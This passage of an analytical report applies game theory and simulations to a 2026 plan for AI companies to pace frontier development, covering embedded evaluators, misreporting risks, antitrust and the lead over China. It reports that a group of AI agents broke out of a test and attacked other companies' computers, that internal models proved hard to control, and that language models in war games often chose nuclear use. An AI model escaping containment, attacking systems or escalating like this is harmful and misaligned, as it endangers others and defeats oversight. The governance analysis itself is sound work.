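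The players' briefs affect the results just as much. A player told that China's priority is to avoid a humiliating second place will refuse deals that a player told to fear loss of control would accept. Most people who play China in Western exercises are also not Chinese officials. Organisers could repeat an exercise with different briefs and facilitators to see which results recur, but few do because each session takes many busy people most of a day.

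### Simulated players

In an evolutionary simulation, a computer plays the game thousands of times. The designer sets the payoffs, the strategies and the share of players that start with each. Players meet in pairs, strategies with higher payoffs become more common, and the simulation records the mix of strategies over time. The Anh Han and colleagues applied this approach to an AI race in 2020 and found that the right policy depended heavily on how soon somebody could win. In a short race, developers who ignored safety tended to win, but this harmed society enough to justify regulation only under some conditions.

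Such a simulation can show whether a good equilibrium is likely to emerge, as well as whether it exists. Gan didn't run one for the monitoring game, but the payoffs determine how it would end. Pausing spreads only if enough players pause at the start:

| Findings a month | Share that must pause at the start |
| --- | --- |
| 0.0319 (the minimum that deters) | 100% |
| 0.035 | 83% |
| 0.04 | 64% |
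| 0.05 | 43% |
| 0.0556 (the most that parties will pay for) | 36% |

With monitoring at 0.04, a player gains nothing by cheating on a partner who pauses, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. But a simulation that starts with half of the players pausing ends with everybody racing, and one that starts with 70 per cent pausing ends with everybody pausing, so a designer could get either result by choosing the starting mix. The percentages are better read here as how confident a government would need to be that its rival will pause before pausing itself, since two governments are not a population in which strategies spread.

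Simulations can also use language models as players. The designer describes a role and a situation to each model, which returns a choice with written reasons. This lets the simulation include bargaining, bluffing and the effect of wording, which a payoff table leaves out. *GT-HarmBench* tested 15 leading models in about 2,000 high-stakes scenarios, and they chose the action that was best for everyone in only 62 per cent of cases. Rule changes based on game theory raised this share by up to 18 per cent. Alessio Buscemi and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models playing developers, regulators and users of AI trusted each other less and cheated more than the equations for the same game predicted.

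In early 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three AI models play the leaders of nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. In 95 per cent of the games at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, and no model chose to give in. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end but far more aggressive when there was a deadline. An AI treaty with an expiry date might therefore seem dangerous in a simulation with a deadline but safe in one without.

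These models are also doubtful stand-ins for governments. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed on important individual actions. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change its actions. Those models are now old, and newer ones may follow a role better. But before using a model to predict how China's government would respond to an offer, a designer should check that changing the described leader's values changes the model's prediction, because if it doesn't, the simulation is evidence only about the language model.

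## A complete test of the 2026 plan for AI companies to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that AI companies slow down together, and leading figures at three rival companies endorsed the idea the same day. Unlike Plan A, this proposal has real participants and almost three months of conduct to examine.

### From a staff statement to a draft law

In July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about the automation of AI research. They saw a real risk that AI would soon improve faster than anyone could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing alone. They didn't ask their employers to slow down. An early version lists 1,171 signatories,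 including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Fist and Khan, in *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, later counted more than 1,300, from every American frontier company. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said at about this time that pacing is "in everyone's interest" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow down. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI now helps build its successors. The other was an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked other companies' computers, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet.

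Pacing, as Amodei uses the word, doesn't mean halting training. Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. The plan has three steps:

1. Embedded evaluators: each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
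2. Democratic coordination: companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
3. Global coordination: the United States and other democracies try to reach agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), responded that "Dario is right" (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Altman agreed that pacing was needed. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said that the details needed work, and none of the three named a speed.

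On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as a one-page pact that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and leaves room for future laws. Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei called it "a start".

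In November, Amodei (2026) outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Its five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI designing its own successors), and pacing the frontier. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

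### The claim and its conditions

Amodei says a coordinated strategy would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". This is a claim that participants would lose nothing they care about by joining, and it applies only to a coordinated slowdown.

Anthropic has committed to embedded evaluators whatever other companies do, though Amodei also wants governments to require the same of other companies. The limits on speed are in the plan's second and third steps, which depend on rivals and governments. In November Amodei added that Anthropic had taken initial steps towards following the legislative framework voluntarily and hoped to formalise them. This goes further than a promise to act if others do, but it doesn't bind the company as a law would.

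The phrase "commercial advantage" could mean that every company keeps its rank, or that no company loses money. Suppose five companies release their next models six months late. Their ranking might not change, but each would wait longer for the revenue from those models. Companies outside the agreement that offer free models would also have six more months to catch up, and a company can't charge as much for its model when a free one is nearly as good. So every participant could lose money even if the slowdown affected them all equally.

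### Who has to agree

The companies that endorsed pacing aren't the only players:

| Party | Without a slowdown | If others slow down and it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading American developers | A race, with the risk of accidents and harsher laws | A bigger lead |
| American developers outside the Accord | A race from behind | A chance to catch up |
| Investors in the leaders | Faster growth, with a higher risk of disaster | Higher returns if their company is the one that keeps going |
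| Chinese developers | A race with fewer chips | A smaller gap |

Investors matter because the companies need their money. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, as Basu reports, while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company went public on 19 November. Its new shareholders have a direct interest in its growth, although those who own shares across the economy would also lose from a disaster. Altman said OpenAI would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay reduces stock market pressure on OpenAI, but the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who also want returns.

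Amazon and Microsoft train their own models but aren't among the Accord's six signatories. Thinking Machines hasn't signed the Accord either. Its chief scientist signed the July statement, but employees can support a slowdown without being able to commit their company to one.

With several companies instead of two governments, the free-rider problem from environmental treaties comes back, because a company can stay out and the rest might slow down anyway. Suppose five equal companies play Gan's game, with commercial control in place of strategic control. If all five hold back, each gets a fifth of the control and a payoff of 1.42, compared with 0.28 if all five race. But a company that stays out while the other four hold back gets 3.2, so it has a reason to join only if its refusal would end the others' restraint or if a law compels it.

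That favours Amodei's legislation over an informal pact, at least for American companies. The Accord's six signatures are weak evidence that the companies would accept real limits. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It requires little that would decide which company wins, much like the shallow treaties that countries found easy to keep.

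### What evaluators can observe

Anthropic's first embedded team comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the decisions behind it and talk to staff, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Their access could reveal broken promises that satellite images or chip counts would not show.

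METR had already tried to measure Anthropic's speed, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

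That range is a problem for any speed limit. Suppose a law allowed companies to progress no more than 1.5 times as fast as before. METR's best estimate would put Anthropic over the limit, but a figure of 1.3 would put it under. The result also depends on which models are counted. METR's benchmark estimate is 1.9 times the old rate with Anthropic's models alone and 1.4 times with every developer's. A regulator that relied on this evidence might punish an honest company.

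Rules about particular actions would be easier to check. Evaluators with access to records and staff could determine whether a company let AI run a research project without human approval or skipped a safety test before a training run. But a company could obey all such rules and still go faster than anyone intended. A broader rule could cover that danger, but nobody could enforce it fairly.

How often evaluators need to catch a secret acceleration depends on how much a company would gain from a lead. In the game with five companies, they would have to expose it in time in at least 61 per cent of cases, even if all four rivals responded by racing. With two companies the figure was 32 per cent. It is higher with five because sharing control among more companies makes restraint less rewarding, while the prize for winning alone stays the same. If a company that sped up alone would end up with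 only half of the control, the figure falls to 14 per cent. A company therefore needs much less supervision if it expects rivals to copy any advance within months than if it expects a permanent victory.

Anthropic's unilateral step also covers only Anthropic, so rivals can learn whether Anthropic is keeping its promises, but Anthropic learns nothing about them. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, did spend three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. METR reported in October that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, a type of training, when the test began. OpenAI now monitors them for its most capable models. It is a good sign that outsiders found a gap and the company closed it, but a three-week test can't show what a company does for the rest of the year.

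### What companies could misreport

A company subject to a speed limit would want to look slow to regulators and fast to investors. Because both read the same public reports, a large lie in either direction carries some risk. But it could still choose the most convenient wording for a figure that nobody else can see.

Anthropic's risk report from August shows how much wording can matter. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative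 than "less than two".

The public statement may have been correct, and nothing in the episode proves an intention to mislead, but the statement left out important uncertainty. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If no outsider had been given access, readers would have had only Anthropic's account.

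They still can't check METR's assessment. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, because a full account of how AI speeds up research at Anthropic could help its rivals do the same. Anthropic faces a commercial version of the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control.

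METR could publish its main conclusions, say that evidence was redacted and describe it in general terms. That is much better than silence, though the public has to trust METR's judgement. A second evaluator with access to the same evidence would make it easier to tell a sound conclusion from a mistake.

### Who would punish a violation

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic has no veto over what the evaluators publish, so it couldn't stop them from reporting that it had broken a promise. The Accord is voluntary, and METR has no power to fine Anthropic or stop a training run, so any punishment would come from employees, customers, journalists and politicians.

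Amodei has more faith than most in this kind of pressure. He describes a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice and the others copy it to compete for staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice.

This mechanism can work without any agreement, but it suits some practices better than others. Job applicants can see whether a company has embedded evaluators, which a large company can easily afford, but not whether it secretly trained a model faster than promised. In Gan's two-player example, a reputation for restraint would have to be worth at least 0.7 to a company to remove the temptation to speed up alone, but a company that speeds up secretly keeps that reputation until it is found out.

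Rivals could respond to a violation by speeding up too, but that would end the slowdown. If they jointly refused to deal with the violator, a court might treat the refusal as an illegal boycott.

A law could impose fines. Suppose evaluators catch half of all violations and the fine is the only penalty. In the two-player example, a fine of 1.4 would be enough to deter a violation. With five equal companies and a winner that takes everything, the fine would have to be about 3.6, more than the 3.2 the violation could bring. A company that expected to win everything might also expect to be too powerful to fine. For the most valuable violations, the government would need the power to stop a training run before it finished.

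### What happens as rivals close the gap

Amodei accepts that pacing within democracies can't last longer than their lead over China allows. If American companies slow down by more than that lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will pull ahead.

Suppose American companies would reach a dangerous level of capability next December and Chinese companies six months later. If the American companies take four extra months, they reach that level two months before the Chinese companies, and if they take six, both reach it at the same time. Chinese progress might also slow down, because Chinese developers learn from American ones. The last column is based on the assumption that each month of American delay causes half a month of Chinese delay.

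| American lead | Longest delay if China doesn't slow | Longest delay if China slows half as much |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months |

These delays use up the whole lead. To keep half of it, American companies could wait only half as long.

Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two". Some estimates put the American lead at six to twelve months. If China doesn't slow at all, a one-year delay would use up the lead even on the highest estimate. American companies therefore can't slow down for as long as Amodei wants and still keep their lead, as Amodei promises they will, unless China slows almost as much. The claim depends on the third step, which is the one the companies have the least influence over.

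Amodei would also keep American export controls on chips, which could lengthen the lead and so allow a longer delay. But if the controls are permanent, the United States can't offer to lift them in return for Chinese restraint.

A smaller gap would weaken compliance at home as well. A company that expects the slowdown to end when China gets close has a reason to prepare for the race that would follow, for instance by buying more chips. Faster progress makes a lead in that race matter more. If companies now improve their models twice as fast as before, a six-month lead covers what used to be a year of progress.

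### What companies have done since September

The companies have kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Epoch AI found that it set a record on an index that combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it within days. Google's Gemini 4 Neon followed on 18 November and was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

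These releases don't show that the endorsements were insincere. Pacing, in Amodei's sense, allows new models, and the companies may have trained these largely before September. A company that had slowed down from a very high speed could still be releasing models quickly, so we would need to know what it would otherwise have done to tell whether it had slowed. Carbon credits had the same problem, and chemical plants earned them for destroying gas they might never have produced otherwise. Evaluators could help establish a baseline by recording a company's training plans before it agrees to a limit.

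The evidence on access is clearer. Anthropic announced its employee-like access for METR on 15 October, about a month after committing to it. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic has therefore begun to carry out this unilateral part of the plan.

There is less evidence on delays. Delaying a share sale isn't the same as delaying a model. Axios reported that OpenAI paused its own training after the Hugging Face incident, but that was before Amodei's plan and in response to a particular failure.

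On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and both companies had struggled to control them in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

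This makes the release calendar an even worse measure of pace. A company could delay a model's public release while using it to build the next one, and customers would see restraint while the research sped up. Any test of compliance has to include models that the company hasn't released.

### Should the leader write the rules?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. In Karpf's view, Anthropic is winning the race, and every part of the plan benefits it. The government would require rivals to adopt practices Anthropic already follows, and Anthropic could revise its own commitments whenever they got in the way.

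Karpf also doubts that evaluators can stay independent inside a company that pays its own staff far more. If the industry matches those salaries, it is paying the people who judge it. If it doesn't, the evaluators will eventually want jobs at the company. Amodei compares them to supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires those supervisors and backs them with large fines. Karpf thinks a closer comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before its collapse. SE Gyges, whom Karpf quotes, adds that METR is too small and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

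Later events have answered some of this. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and publicly disagreed with the company about the warning threshold. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. Amodei also calls for legislation in his November essay, so he and Karpf agree that voluntary oversight isn't enough.

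The objection about power still stands, because Anthropic can end the arrangement and a small team can miss a lot. Funding is also unsettled. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity, but Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI, so it may be reluctant to offend the developers. A levy on all frontier companies, paid to a public body that chooses the evaluators, would remove much of this conflict of interest. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

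### An antitrust exemption as cover for collusion

American antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors because they usually hurt customers. An agreement to improve products more slowly resembles an agreement to produce less. Customers wait longer for better models, and each company can spend less on keeping up. An exemption would take away customers' right to sue, and companies could easily use safety as an excuse because outsiders can't easily tell which delays are necessary. Critics can add that no company needs its rivals' permission to make its own models safe.

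Four consumers made part of this argument in court on 18 September. Their lawsuit, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. They want an injunction and three times their damages.

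*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes another way to structure safety talks.

The main reply is that the law can also deter cooperation that would benefit the public. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that joint testing, shared information and pooled resources could reduce catastrophic risks, and that antitrust policy could allow them without giving up its core principles. An agreement on the pace of development is harder to defend, and Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause.

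An earlier paper, *Coordinated Pausing*, suggests how to separate the two. It describes four versions of a pause triggered by dangerous test results:

- Developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure.
- Developers agree with each other to pause under certain conditions.
- Developers use the same auditor and agree to pause if any model fails its tests.
- The law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

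The second and third depend on agreements between competitors, so they carry the most antitrust risk. In the fourth, companies follow a law instead of making a deal, and the government decides how much delay the danger justifies. The fourth best answers the suspicion of collusion, as long as the companies don't write the law.

Until such a law exists, the Buist case makes joining more expensive, because companies face a lawsuit for allegedly coordinating, while the Accord sets no legal penalty for refusing to slow down. In a payoff table for the companies, the expected legal costs should be subtracted from C, the value of mutual restraint.

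### If foreign developers don't slow down

Some critics think the plan is self-defeating. On the day Amodei's essay came out, David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, promoted the argument that a slowdown lets adversaries without the same qualms catch up. The United States would then have given up its ability to set the rules and would face the same dangerous technology in the hands of a rival government. Sacks also challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and said a refusal would show the plan to be a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they regulate.

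Amodei replies that the slowdown should last no longer than the American lead. That is a good answer to the fear of falling behind, though the lead would still shrink. There is also a case for using up part of the lead, because it has value only if the leader can control what it builds. Several months of safety work may be worth more than several months of distance from China. That depends on how the risk of an American accident compares with the risk of a Chinese victory, and neither side has a reliable estimate of either risk.

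Sacks's challenge is a poor test of motives because, in a prisoner's dilemma, a company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down will still refuse to slow down alone. It is a fairer test when applied to accepting evaluators, which a company can do without losing the race, and Anthropic did act first on that.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

People can support the same rule for different reasons. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle illustrated this with bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable argument for them. Bootleggers had a financial reason to support the bans, because they closed the legal competition for a day.

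Such coalitions can affect the details of a rule. In 1977 the US Congress in effect required new coal-fired power stations to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned clean coal. Environmental groups supported this, as did eastern mining interests, who feared that power stations would otherwise switch from high-sulphur eastern coal to cleaner western coal. A plain limit on emissions could have cut pollution more cheaply.

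The July statement's signatories look like Baptists, but many of them also own shares in their employers, and one person can be both Baptist and bootlegger. A leading company that already meets a proposed standard is in the bootleggers' position, whatever its executives believe. Yandle's idea is a reason to check a rule for details that help its supporters more than they help the cause, but it doesn't show that the rule is bad.

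The form of the limit is such a detail for pacing. Suppose the leader's capability is 100 on some scale and a follower's is 80. If both may advance by only 10 a year, the follower stays 20 behind while the rule lasts. If a rule instead sets a ceiling of 110 for everyone, the follower can catch up. Someone who cared only about the danger at the frontier might accept either rule, but the leader should prefer the first. Amodei's phrase "pacing the frontier" could describe both, so we will learn more from the wording of a bill than from the essays.

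A requirement to host a permanent team of evaluators also imposes a fixed cost that is negligible for a trillion-dollar company but could keep a small one out of the market. Lawmakers could limit the requirement to companies that train the most capable models.

### When a weak rule makes AI less safe

A slowdown law could also end up much weaker than its supporters intended. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari, 2025) models one way a weak law could backfire. In the model, one company builds a general AI system and another adapts it for a particular use. Each can invest in safety and performance, and they share the revenue. A regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies.

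They find that a weak minimum for the second company alone can make the final product less safe. In an invented example with no rule, the developer puts in 4 units of safety and the second company adds 2, for a total of 6. The developer doesn't put in less, because the second company wouldn't make up the difference and the product would sell badly. If a law then requires the second company's product to have at least 5 units, the developer can put in just 1, knowing that the second company will have to add 4. The total falls from 6 to 5, whereas a minimum of 7 would have raised it.

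Laufer and colleagues also find that suitable standards for both companies can leave both better off, because each can rely on the other not to cut corners.

The backfiring result doesn't apply to Amodei's proposal as written, since its rules fall on frontier developers. It would become relevant if Congress exempted them and regulated only the hospitals, banks and software firms that use their models. The more hopeful result only loosely resembles Amodei's argument for common rules, because in the economic model a developer and its business customer share revenue from one product, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI compete for revenue. The economic model also assumes that safety makes the final product more valuable, but much of the danger that worries Amodei arises during training and internal use, before there is a product to sell.

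### The verdicts

Embedded evaluators do much better in these tests than the slowdown they are supposed to verify. The table covers the claim that companies can slow down together without losing their commercial advantage or the American lead.

| Test | Verdict | Evidence | What would change it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joining | Not met for limits on speed; met by Anthropic for evaluators | Rivals endorsed pacing but named no speed. Some American developers and all Chinese ones are outside the Accord. | A law that covers every American frontier developer, and a matching Chinese commitment |
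| Complying when unobserved | Not shown | Evaluators have deep access at Anthropic, but estimates of its speed range from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. | Permanent evaluators at every leading company, and rules about actions they can check |
| Reporting truthfully | Partly met | Outside reviewers added important context to Anthropic's public figure, but the company redacted most of the key evidence. | A second evaluator with full access, and common standards for reports |
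| Punishing violations | Not met | The Accord is voluntary, evaluators can only publish, and a lawsuit targets the alleged coordination. | Legal power to stop a training run, with large fines for lesser violations |
| Lasting as capabilities grow | Not met without China | A delay of a year would use up a 12-month lead if China didn't slow. | Chinese restraint that both sides can verify, or evidence of a much longer lead |
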